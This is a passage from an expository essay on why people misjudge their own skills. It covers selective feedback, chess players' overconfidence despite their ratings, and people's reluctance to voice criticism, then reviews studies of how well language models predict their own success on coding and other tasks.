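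The potters and the hiring manager both see only some of the results, but they err in opposite directions. The manager overrates her skill because she mostly sees successes she did little to bring about, while the disappointed potters underrate theirs because they have only their failures to go on. Selective feedback should therefore lead people to underrate the skills they dropped early, and perhaps to overrate themselves at jobs where most attempts succeed whoever makes them. It does not explain why people lean towards overconfidence in general.

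People's self-ratings can drift slightly upward even when they receive every result. *A newly detected bias in self-evaluation* reports that people react less to feedback the more highly they think of themselves. Suppose someone rates herself 5 out of 10 and gets one good result and one bad one of equal size. A result moves her rating by 0.50 when it is 5, by 0.45 when it is 5.5, and by 0.55 when it is 4.5, so she ends at 5.05 whichever result comes first.

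Good result first: 5 + 0.50 − 0.45 = 5.05

Bad result first: 5 − 0.50 + 0.55 = 5.05

She ends slightly above where she began, whichever result comes first, although the two should have cancelled out. Among people who trusted their feedback, the measured bias was only about 1% of the size of the feedback, so it can't explain much overconfidence unless it builds up over many rounds.

### Forecasters and doctors

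Hogarth later called a field kind if people in it get accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if their feedback is absent or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a teacher's blog post, repeats his example of weather forecasting as a kind field. Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer made the idea more exact in a 2015 paper, whose abstract Brooker quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). They distinguish the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they use it, and call an environment kind when the two match. The hiring manager's settings do not match, because she learns from the people she hired and then uses what she learned to judge all applicants.

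A weather forecaster avoids nearly all of the problems above. She learns the next day whether it rained, and there is little room to dispute the answer. Her forecast doesn't affect the weather, so she sees how her 10% forecasts turned out as well as her 90% ones. She also makes enough forecasts for luck to average out. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that American forecasters were well calibrated. When they gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time.

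*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of a 1981 paper) reports that doctors greatly overestimated the chance that patients at an outpatient clinic had pneumonia. Its most quoted finding is that diagnoses made with about 88% confidence were right about 20% of the time.

But the doctors responded correctly to the relative value of different symptoms, and they seemed to take proper account of how common the disease was. Like the woman with the ten quiz questions, they had some discrimination but very poor calibration. If the clinic had been able to X-ray only a few patients, the doctors' judgments would have helped it choose which ones.

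The two professions differ in more than feedback. Forecasters state probabilities every working day, while doctors mostly decide whether to treat. Missing a case of pneumonia is also worse than treating a cough too aggressively, and a doctor who has decided to treat as a precaution may give a high probability of pneumonia to match that decision. The comparison is consistent with good feedback producing good calibration, but it can't isolate feedback as the cause.

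*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* reports a more direct test. Sixty-nine trainee doctors diagnosed written cases and rated their confidence, and 34 of them received feedback on their diagnoses. The trainees were overconfident by about 18 points out of 100 on average, and feedback made no reliable difference.

| Average confidence rating | No feedback | Feedback |
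|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Incorrect diagnoses | 5.30 | 5.11 |

The trainees who got feedback became less confident in their correct diagnoses, but hardly less confident in their wrong ones. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group, so it may not replicate. One possible explanation is that a trainee who learns she misread one case has reason to trust herself less, but can't tell which later diagnoses to doubt.

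People judge their own accuracy better when someone else compares their confidence with their results. In the experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) that Plous describes, people were 65% to 70% confident when they were right about half the time. The same researchers later gave 12 acquaintances sessions of 200 general knowledge questions, and after each session showed them statistics on how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. Their calibration improved, and the improvement carried over to some other tasks but not all. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* also concludes that a great deal of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, but that people rarely get such practice in life.

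### Players who know their rating

Poor feedback may not be the main obstacle to accurate self-assessment, since students who sit several exams on one course get better feedback than most people and still misjudge themselves. Hacker and colleagues (2000) found that students' predictions followed their own earlier predictions more than their earlier results, and that weak students stayed optimistic despite their earlier marks. Ferraro (2010) also found lasting overconfidence among weak economics students. But students' forecasts partly reflect an intention to work harder this time, and a course gives them only a few exams to learn from.

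Tournament chess is a much harder test of the argument. Every serious player has an Elo rating, a number computed from past games that predicts the results of future ones. Organisers update it after each tournament and print it beside the player's name. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 players from 22 countries, who had been playing in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. It asked players for their official rating and for the rating they thought would reflect their true current ability.

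Players knew their ratings. On average they thought that their true ability was 89 points higher. UCLA Anderson Review reports that about 60% considered their rating too low, four times as many as considered it too high. The usual Elo formula shows how large an error of 89 points is. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should expect this share of the points between them:

Expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

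With *d* = 89, the share is about 62.5%, so these players expected to score five points for every three scored by an equally rated opponent. They made the same kind of error when asked to predict the results of imaginary ten-game matches, so the phrase "true ability" is unlikely to explain it.

Young (2025) reports that the researchers looked up the ratings again after six months and after a year, and found no evidence that the overconfident players had really been better than their ratings, as improving players often are for a while. After a year, only 11.3% of them had reached the rating they claimed. That is a slightly strict test on its own, since a player who claimed 100 points more and gained 90 would fail it.

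Daniel Simons, one of the four chess researchers, found a similar pattern among bridge players in *Unskilled and optimistic*. The players got their results at every session and knew how they ranked against one another, but they still predicted better scores than they got.

These findings are even stronger evidence than the exams against the hopeful reading of Carter and Dunning, though they don't undermine the narrower argument about missing information. But Carter and Dunning also wanted to explain the overconfidence that psychologists keep finding, and chess players show plenty of it even though their feedback has almost none of the usual defects. Something besides missing information must contribute to their overconfidence, and it probably affects people outside chess too.

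The double burden does little to explain the players' overconfidence, because nobody needs to be good at chess to read a rating. The lowest-rated players did overrate themselves most, while the top players were accurate, and APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* takes this as a clear illustration of the idea that the unskilled don't know what they don't know. A weak player could be trusting his own impression of his moves over his rating, since the moves look sound to him for the same reason that he played them. The double burden would then still apply, but he would have had better evidence and given it too little weight. Dunning told the magazine that overconfidence is inevitable and that people have to manage it.

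A better defence of the argument is that feedback may have made the chess players far more accurate than they would otherwise have been. Heck and colleagues had no comparison group of players without ratings, but the debaters in Ehrlinger's study, who heard no results during their tournament, can serve as a rough one. The bottom quarter of debaters overestimated their share of wins by 37 percentage points and the top quarter by 18, while the chess players overestimated how they would do against an equal opponent by an average of about 12.5. The two studies differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much. But an error of 89 rating points is also small compared with the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster, so the players probably had a good idea of how they ranked against one another, even though most overrated themselves.

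Ratings also don't show why a player wins or loses. A chess player who has been rated about 1500 for ten years knows how often he loses, but he can blame each loss on a careless move that he believes he won't repeat. A stronger player who had watched a dozen of those games could tell him whether he was making the same mistake every time.

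## What other people know and do not say

People notice a good deal about one another's skill, so others may already have some of the information that self-assessment lacks. A stronger player, for example, may have spotted a mistake years ago and never mentioned it. This information can fail to help because other people withhold or soften it, or because they say it plainly and the person does not believe them. These two problems are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

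### Ninety seconds of a weather report

In an experiment by Borkenau and Liebler (1993), participants were filmed for about 90 seconds as they walked into a room, sat down at a table, read out a standard weather report and left. Strangers watched the video and rated each person's intelligence. Dunning reports in *Strangers to ourselves?* (2006) that the strangers' ratings predicted intelligence test scores just as well as the participants' ratings of themselves did.

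Even so, the strangers' judgments were not very accurate. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) reports that strangers' ratings of intelligence usually correlate with test scores at about .3, and peers' ratings at .22 to .27. In the meta-analysis of cognitive ability described earlier, self-ratings correlated at .33. With correlations of this size, choosing the higher-rated of two random people would identify the more intelligent one about 57 to 61 times in 100.

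In other cases that Dunning cites, peers predicted how someone would do better than the person did. Junior surgeons' ratings of one another strongly predicted who would do well in a surgical exam, while their self-ratings did not. The raters were as inexperienced as the people they rated, so their advantage didn't come from expertise. Among naval officers, peers' ratings of leadership predicted early promotion better than the officers' own ratings.

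The naval result is the weaker of the two. Promotion depends on what other people think of an officer, so his peers' ratings could predict it even if they were all wrong about his leadership. An exam avoids that problem, but comparisons of this kind can be lopsided in another way. A person rates herself once, while researchers often average the ratings of several colleagues, which cancels out some of their individual errors. Suppose each of *n* colleagues' ratings correlates with skill at *r*, and any two colleagues' ratings correlate with each other at *q*:

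Correlation of the average rating with skill = *r* × √(*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *q*))

Suppose ten colleagues rate an employee's skill, and each rating correlates at .3 with her actual skill and at .3 with each of the other ratings. The average of the ten ratings then correlates with her skill at .49. If her own rating also correlates with her skill at .3, the colleagues' average is more accurate than her self-assessment, but none of them could have given her that assessment alone, because each colleague's rating is only as accurate as her own.

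Outsiders can also make accurate predictions about a person using only what that person already knows. Epley and Dunning (2004) asked college students to rate their romantic relationships on five dimensions and answer three quick questions about them. Strangers who read only these answers predicted as accurately as the students whether the couples would still be together six months later. The students knew far more about their relationships than the strangers did, so they must have neglected or misread some of what they knew.

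### What others see and what they miss

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire predicted that people would judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as a tendency to worry, and worse on traits that people badly want to have or to lack, such as intelligence. She compared people's self-ratings with ratings by friends and strangers. According to Neubauer and colleagues' summary of the results, people and their raters both judged extraversion well, but only the person judged anxiety well and only others judged intelligence well.

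Some people rated themselves too high and others too low, and the self-ratings had almost no relation to reality, so the errors did not look like simple vanity. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that people close to a person often gave more flattering ratings than the person did, but still rated the smartest people above the less smart. In the terms used earlier for confidence, friends had a worse average error but better discrimination.

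Vazire nevertheless thinks motives are largely to blame. In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, she argues that people have so much at stake when they judge themselves that strong motives distort their judgments, which can be too low as well as too high. Vazire and Carlson accept that some blind spots probably come from a lack of information. If motives are the main cause, people should be worst at judging the abilities that matter most to their self-worth.

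Neubauer and colleagues tested six abilities in 233 Austrian pupils aged about 14 and 215 aged about 18. Pupils rated themselves on each ability right after taking its test, which should have helped them. Two randomly chosen classmates also rated each pupil, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. This gave the classmates some help too, since by the formula above, averaging two raters would raise a correlation of .30 to about .37. The table shows who judged five of the abilities with reasonable accuracy.

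| Ability | At 14 | At 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Both | Both |
| Creative | Both | Both |
| Verbal | Classmates only | Classmates, and pupils to some extent |
| Spatial | Neither | Pupils only |
| Handling other people's emotions | Pupils only | Both, though classmates only slightly |

Few people want to be bad at maths, so Vazire's account implies that pupils should misjudge their numerical ability. They judged it well, perhaps because school makes it visible. Their judgements of their verbal ability fit her account better, but missing information could explain those too. A pupil doesn't notice the words he never thinks of using, but a classmate with a larger vocabulary may notice that they are missing when he speaks.

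Later studies found more accurate self-knowledge. In *Love is not blind* (Hofer, Macher and Neubauer, 2022), 238 people took tests of the same six abilities, and a romantic partner, a close friend and an acquaintance rated each person. People were at least moderately accurate about all six of their own abilities. Their partners were about as accurate, and both partners and friends could add information to the person's own view of some abilities.

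Hofer, Langmann and colleagues tested the abilities of 175 young adults and compared the results with ratings from the young adults themselves, people who knew them, and strangers who had spent three minutes with them on a speed date. The young adults were the best judges of most of their own abilities. But only people who knew them could judge their verbal intelligence, and only the strangers could judge their spatial intelligence. A three-minute date seems unlikely to reveal spatial intelligence, so that last result may be a fluke. The differences in accuracy were not related to how much an ability mattered to people's self-worth or how easily strangers could observe it, which counts against Vazire's explanation, at least for abilities.

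Other people therefore hold some of the missing information, but less than Dunning's examples suggest. They seem to have the most to add about verbal ability, which they judged more accurately than the person did in two of these three studies.

### Four people out of 155

A person can benefit from what others have noticed only if those others mention it. *Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people would point out an obvious and easily corrected flaw. Researchers with a line of red marker across the nose, a smudge of chocolate or smeared lipstick approached people on a university campus, asked them several questions face to face, then gave them a survey. Of 212 people, 57 said they hadn't noticed anything, which the research team found hard to believe. Of the 155 who said they had noticed, four had told the researcher.

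Most of the others said they hadn't wanted to embarrass her or seem rude or judgmental. Only 3% of their comments mentioned that telling her might have helped.

When so few people speak up, silence means very little. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that she has something on her face, and she then talks to ten people who don't mention it. If *s* is the share of people who would keep quiet about a mark, and each decides independently:

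Chance that she has a mark = 0.1 × *s*¹⁰ ÷ (0.1 × *s*¹⁰ + 0.9)

If she assumes that half of all people would tell her, the chance falls from 10% to about 1 in 9,000, and she can stop worrying. But if 97.4% keep quiet, as in the campus study, it falls only to about 8%. She has learned almost nothing from the ten conversations, but she will feel reassured if she overestimates how frank people are.

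Pointing out a smudge is different from criticizing someone's skills, and people might be franker with someone they know. So the same researchers recruited 50 pairs of friends, roommates and romantic partners, and asked one member of each pair to think of some constructive criticism for the other, ideally about something they had never discussed. The topics included reckless driving, poor time management and lack of focus. Before the conversation, both people said whether they would go ahead if they had the choice. Of those due to receive the criticism, 86% wanted to hear it, but only 48% of those due to give it wanted to give it.

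Forty-three people wanted criticism and 24 were willing to give it. Even if every willing giver had been paired with someone who wanted criticism, 19 people would have gone without it.

The people giving criticism underestimated how much their partners wanted to hear it, guessing about 5.2 out of 10 when the partners put it at 7.0. Fear of damaging the relationship didn't predict these guesses. Givers guessed lower when they expected to feel uncomfortable themselves or thought the criticism would be of little use.

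The people who had asked for honesty seem to have meant it, since on the whole they did not regret it. They rated the value of the criticism at 7.1 out of 10 beforehand and 6.6 afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. (Abi-Esber and colleagues describe the change as a slight rise, but the averages they report show a slight fall.)

In another experiment, 561 people recalled a time when someone did something badly without realising it and nobody told them. Those who had kept quiet guessed the other person's wish to be told at 4.2 out of 10, while those who had made the mistake rated their own wish at 7.8. This probably overstates the gap, because the two groups were remembering different events. People can recall their own unnoticed mistakes only if they later found out about them, and those may be the mistakes with the worst consequences. Asking the silent witnesses to imagine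 themselves in the other person's place raised their guess to 5.8, still well below 7.8.

One of the four authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. According to the author note, she helped with the idea and the writing of this paper but had no role in the investigation or the analysis.

### Polite appraisals

People who have to give feedback can still soften it. In the last of Abi-Esber and colleagues' experiments, 102 students gave a practice speech, heard comments from a partner, and then gave the speech again. The best final speech would win $50, and the winner's partner would get $25, so partners had a reason to give useful comments. They also had a form listing what to look for, such as eye contact and "ums". On average they made about ten comments, of which 5.5 were praise and 3.9 were criticism. In fewer than four of the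 ten, they told the speaker what to change.

Speakers who received more constructive comments improved more. The researchers didn't assign the amount of criticism at random, so part of the link may be that speeches with obvious faults were easier both to criticise and to improve. The praise may also have been sincere. To show that people inflate feedback, a study has to compare what they say to someone's face with what they think or what they say in private.

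Abi-Esber and colleagues summarise older research on people's reluctance to give negative feedback. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser studied people's reluctance to pass on bad news and found that people worry the receiver will associate them with it. Fisher (1979) found that managers tend to avoid giving employees critical feedback. Waung and Highhouse (1997) found that when people can't avoid giving feedback, they make it too positive, partly to prevent conflict.

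In a 2013 survey covering 53 countries, only 5% of employees believed their managers gave them candid and critical feedback. This is weaker evidence of withheld criticism than it seems, because an employee who hears no criticism can't tell whether her manager is being polite or has nothing to criticise. For the same reason, she can't tell how much of a good appraisal she deserved.

The damage depends on how people inflate their judgments. If a manager adds two points to everyone's appraisal, employees who know her habit can subtract two. But if she never gives a score below 7 out of 10, employees who deserve a 4, a 6 and a 7 will all get a 7, and none of them can work out which score they deserve, even if they know her habit. The one who deserves a 4 can misjudge herself even if she is modest and attentive.

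All of this evidence suggests that people giving feedback often withhold or soften criticism, but it doesn't show what happens when someone is blunt.

### When the criticism arrives

Sheldon, Ames and Dunning tested whether people discount accurate criticism by showing the business students described earlier their actual scores on a test of emotional intelligence. Even with this feedback, the low scorers were much less interested than the top scorers in the half-price book, and more inclined to question the test's accuracy or relevance.

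Whether someone wants a book is an indirect measure of whether he believes his score. The low scorers' doubts about the test are more direct evidence. Any single test deserves some doubt, but the top scorers took the same test and were less likely to question it.

Even so, the low scorers weren't necessarily protecting their pride. Suppose a man's colleagues have told him for years that he is an 8 out of 10 with people, and a test gives him a 3. If he sensibly gives one unfamiliar test a weight of .3 against everything he has heard before, his new estimate is:

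8 + .3 × (3 − 8) = 6.5

If he really is a 3, he still overrates himself by 3.5 points. He discounted the accurate feedback because he had taken earlier, inflated feedback at face value. Researchers who measure only his reaction to the test can't tell this from vanity.

Chess ratings provide a cleaner test because politeness does not inflate them. The players had received years of accurate feedback, yet most still thought their rating was too low. This supports the claim that people discount accurate feedback. Biased feedback is an unlikely explanation, unless friends at the club had been telling the players that their losses were bad luck.

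The self-serving bias is the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on something else. Suppose a salesman makes ten pitches and five succeed. He takes credit for all five, but decides that three of the five customers who said no couldn't have afforded the product, so he doesn't count them. He remembers five successes in seven fair attempts, or 71%. All three excuses may be true, but his mistake is that he never asks how many of the five buyers would have bought from anyone.

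The chess survey offers slight evidence of the same thing. Good luck should raise about as many ratings as bad luck lowers, but far more players considered their rating too low than too high. Weak students who kept predicting good marks after a series of bad ones may have been making similar excuses.

People do accept some bad news, however. Players of the word game rated themselves lower once they saw the words they had missed, and so did people who heard that they had done badly on a general knowledge test. The students who practised their speeches seem to have used at least some of the criticism they got.

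Some of these people were told something they could check or act on, such as a missing word or a habit of looking at the floor. The business students were told what they were like, which is harder to check and easier to dispute. That may be why they reacted differently, but people who took the general knowledge test also got little more than a bad score, and they accepted it. How much the subject matters to someone may be just as important. The graduate students who accepted that they had missed flaws in other people's studies made an exception for their own research.

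Other people may withhold criticism from us, and we may also discount some of what we do hear. Take the cook whose guests compliment the dishes they like and keep quiet about the rest. Suppose she feeds a hundred people in a year and fifty dislike the meal, but only five say so. She dismisses four of those complaints, deciding that one guest was fussy, another had a cold, and two never like anything. She concludes that one guest in a hundred had a bad dinner. Even if she believed every complaint, she would still not know about the other forty-five guests who disliked the meal.

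## What a language model can know about its own abilities

A language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions or write code. Someone who asks a model to fix a bug can also ask how likely the model is to succeed, and it will reply with a figure such as 85%. That figure is a self-assessment, whether or not the model has anything like a belief about its chances. Unlike many people, the model has not had friends overpraise its work out of politeness, but it may still lack the information needed for an accurate estimate.

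### Where the figure could come from

Most of the text a model learns from is older than the model, so it contains a lot about which problems people find hard, some information about how earlier models performed, and almost nothing about the new model's own performance. If the text is full of complaints that language models can't multiply three-digit numbers, a new model may repeat the complaint while multiplying them correctly. The text may also make tasks look easier than they are, since people tend to publish the code that worked and not their failed attempts.

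A developer can add facts about a model in later training, or in the instructions that precede a conversation. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly reports that it is GPT-4o, made by OpenAI. A developer could also tell a model that it solves 40% of the problems on some coding test. If the model then said 40% for every problem on that test, it would have no confidence gap, but like the man who wrote 50% beside every quiz answer, it would show no discrimination between the problems it solves and those it fails.

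To tell the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, a model needs information that varies from one question to the next. Some of this could come from internal signals as it processes a question. When it has to name the author of an obscure novel, one name might be much more probable than the others, or twenty might be about equally probable. Such a signal is specific to the model and the question, but it shows how strongly the model favors an answer, and a strongly favored answer can be wrong, as it was for the student who turned over the A and the 7.

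A model can also see results while it works, such as a program crashing or a user objecting. These results are direct evidence of its skill, but it usually loses them when the conversation ends. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with human forecasters, who write down their predictions and check them later. A model that has failed at a thousand similar tasks has no record of those failures when it starts the next one, unless someone supplies the record or uses it in training.

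### Predicting success on 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on these estimates in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* The first used 1,140 short programming tasks. The researchers showed each task to models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama families and asked each model how likely it was to solve the task in one attempt. This estimate, made before the attempt, is the model's in-advance confidence. They also told the model that failing after a favourable prediction would be a very serious mistake. In a separate session, the model tried the task.

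The researchers switched off lengthy reasoning before replies in models capable of it, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances. The models therefore had no results to base their estimates on, only what they had learned in training and whatever internal signals the task produced.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. The more capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident, and they also seemed better at this prediction. The GPT and Llama models showed neither trend, although several of them predicted better than most of the Claude models. Making a model better at tasks evidently doesn't always make it better at predicting which ones it can do.

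### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The second experiment supplied results. A model received nine contracts in turn, each paying $1 for solving a coding task and charging $1 for failing. It stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code worked, and everything that had happened stayed in view when the next contract arrived. Each contract had an even chance of being one the model could solve:

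Expected profit per contract = $0.50 × share of solvable tasks accepted − $0.50 × share of unsolvable tasks accepted

A model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average, and a perfect judge would earn 50 cents a contract. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences of nine and describe two models in detail:

| | Contracts accepted | Discrimination | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Fell to about half by the fifth contract | Did not improve | Rose |
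| GPT-4.1 | Hardly changed | Improved slightly | Stayed near zero |

The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

Sonnet 3.5 could earn more without getting any better at telling easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose a model rates its chances on ten contracts at between 65% and 95%, and five are solvable. If it accepts all ten, it wins $5 and loses $5. If it accepts only the five it rates above 85%, and four of them are solvable, it makes $3. It earns more because it is more selective, even though its ratings are the same in both cases.

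The models' stated confidence improved less than their decisions. A model that accepted every contract would see about four failures in the first eight, yet every model's average stated confidence was still above 50% at the ninth. The failures were in the conversation, so lack of evidence can't fully explain this. The models neglected some of the information they had, as the chess players did with their ratings.

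Like the hiring manager, the models that learned to decline contracts received less feedback, because a declined task gave no evidence of whether they could have solved it.

The experiment required less self-knowledge than it seems to. The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. So a model could have earned the maximum by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about itself.

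Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided roughly rationally, given their inflated estimates, and were averse to risk. Their evidence is that each model accepted contracts quite consistently when its estimate was above some cutoff and declined them below it. From the cutoffs they worked out how much each model must value an extra dollar. At the cutoff, accepting and declining are equally good, so if the cutoff is *p*:

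*p* × value of the next dollar = (1 − *p*) × value of the last dollar

With a cutoff of 70%, the next dollar is worth only 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 43%, as much as the last one. Any cutoff between 0 and 100% implies some ratio like this, so this step could not have shown a model to be irrational. It would also be odd to value the next dollar so much less than the last. A simpler explanation may lie in the instructions, which were to decline any contract the model wasn't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model might follow those instructions when deciding and still overstate its chance of success.

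### Confidence during the work

The third experiment used 499 longer tasks, in which a model had to fix a real fault in a software project. It could take up to 70 steps, such as opening a file or running a test, and after each step it estimated its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as a model learned more about the problem.

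Discrimination followed a different pattern. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and a version of GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off were better at separating their successes from their failures at the end than at the start. The Sonnet models improved at first but ended up worse than they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which widened the gap between those tasks and the ones they would fail. But their confidence also rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, which narrowed the gap again. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others on either overconfidence or discrimination.

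Developers have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models in these experiments. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three slightly later models, also since replaced, on 100 harder software tasks. A separate copy of the same model, which could read the project but not run code, estimated the chance of success.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
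|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate on seeing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work began | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC on seeing the finished work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

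Here the models' confidence fell during the work, but the drop was mostly uninformative because it was about as large for attempts that would succeed as for those that would fail. Confidence then jumped when the models saw the finished work. All three were slightly worse at telling successes from failures at that point than before the work began, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

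A finished repair can look convincing to a reviewer who makes the same assumptions as its author. In one task, one copy of the model gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of being right. Another copy, told to look for bugs, traced the new data, found that later code would discard it, and gave the change 25%. The repair failed. The first copy also had the skill to find the fault, but it hadn't looked for reasons to reject the change.

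Asking a model to look for bugs doesn't always help it tell bad repairs from good ones. When asked to do this, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 12 points for bad repairs and 11 points for good ones, so it only became more pessimistic. Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 16 points for bad repairs and 8 points for good ones, which is more useful if the difference isn't due to chance.

GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were both overconfident about every model's repairs, so favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than other models' repairs, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT-5.2-Codex's repairs 19 points higher than its own.

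### Asking about effort instead

Confidence may be the wrong thing to ask a model about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 38 kinds of task, from checkmate puzzles to translating proverbs. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things: the effort required, its understanding of the task, its ability, the task's pleasantness, its self-esteem and the task's relevance to its goals.

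Pleasantness, self-esteem and goals predicted very little. Effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did, and often better. On the harder tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 0.067 AUROC for commercial models and 0.089 for open ones. These averages overstate the advantage because they use whichever of the seven ratings did best for each model, and confidence is one of the seven, so the difference can never be negative. But effort came out ahead too consistently for this selection to explain the whole result.

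Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that effort ratings were less over-optimistic than confidence. This result is harder to interpret, because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 doesn't correspond to a 70% chance of success or to any other probability.

Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability were more informative on recall tasks. A model can go wrong at any step of a long calculation, so the amount of work involved helps predict errors. Recalling a capital city, however, takes about the same work whether the answer is right or wrong.

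The effort ratings seem to contain some information, though perhaps not much, about the particular model and not just about how hard a question looks. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and reported effort still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for text length and an outside rating of difficulty.

The researchers then let six models decline hard questions after considering one or more of these ratings. The table shows the percentage of answered questions that each model got right.

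| | Had to answer | Free to decline | Considered confidence | Considered effort | Considered confidence, effort and ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
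| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Claude gained most from considering effort. Gemini hardly gained at all. Its ratings became more informative when it considered effort or ability, but it rarely declined the questions it had rated as doubtful. The reverse happened with the contracts, where some models' decisions improved more than their estimates.

### Would another model know as much?

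A model can predict its own success by judging how hard a question is, but an outsider could do that equally well. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outsider with the same public evidence lacks. To test for this, researchers give a second model the same evidence about the first and compare how well each predicts the first model's behavior.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict simple facts about its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to continue a list of animals. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on thousands of examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same examples. On new kinds of question, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly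 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

One proposed explanation is that a model predicts the second letter of its answer by working out the answer internally and then reading off the letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as a film review. Llama's advantage in predicting its own behaviour also disappeared on a question closer to self-assessment, whether a model would be swayed by a hint or by a user asking "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5%.

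Even with perfect access of this kind, a model could predict its answer without knowing whether the answer is right, and self-assessment requires both.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Llama may predict Llama better than GPT-4o does only because GPT-4o is a very different model. For a fairer comparison, they tested 21 open models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They measured which sentence in pairs such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep" a model was more likely to produce, then asked it which was better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-twin. However, these models had no special training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did poorly before that training.

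Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the swap with two small models, training each to predict how it would behave if the prompt changed, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that people or programs predict a model's behaviour better from its own explanation of an answer than from another model's explanation of the same answer. But the other model always came from a different family, so Song's objection applies here too.

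Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from an exam question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were correct 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This tie shows little, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have worked as well as either model.

When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, presumably because Qwen knew more of the right ones. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on the past results of eight models, including Llama 3 70B. Its predictions beat Llama's own confidence by 0.265 AUROC, so having a record of past results helped much more than being the model under assessment.

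### Reading the signal directly

All these tests depend on what a model reports, so they could miss information that never reaches its answers. Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model changes layer by layer until it produces a word. Researchers can fit a simple formula to these numbers, called a linear probe, using examples where they know whether the model succeeded:

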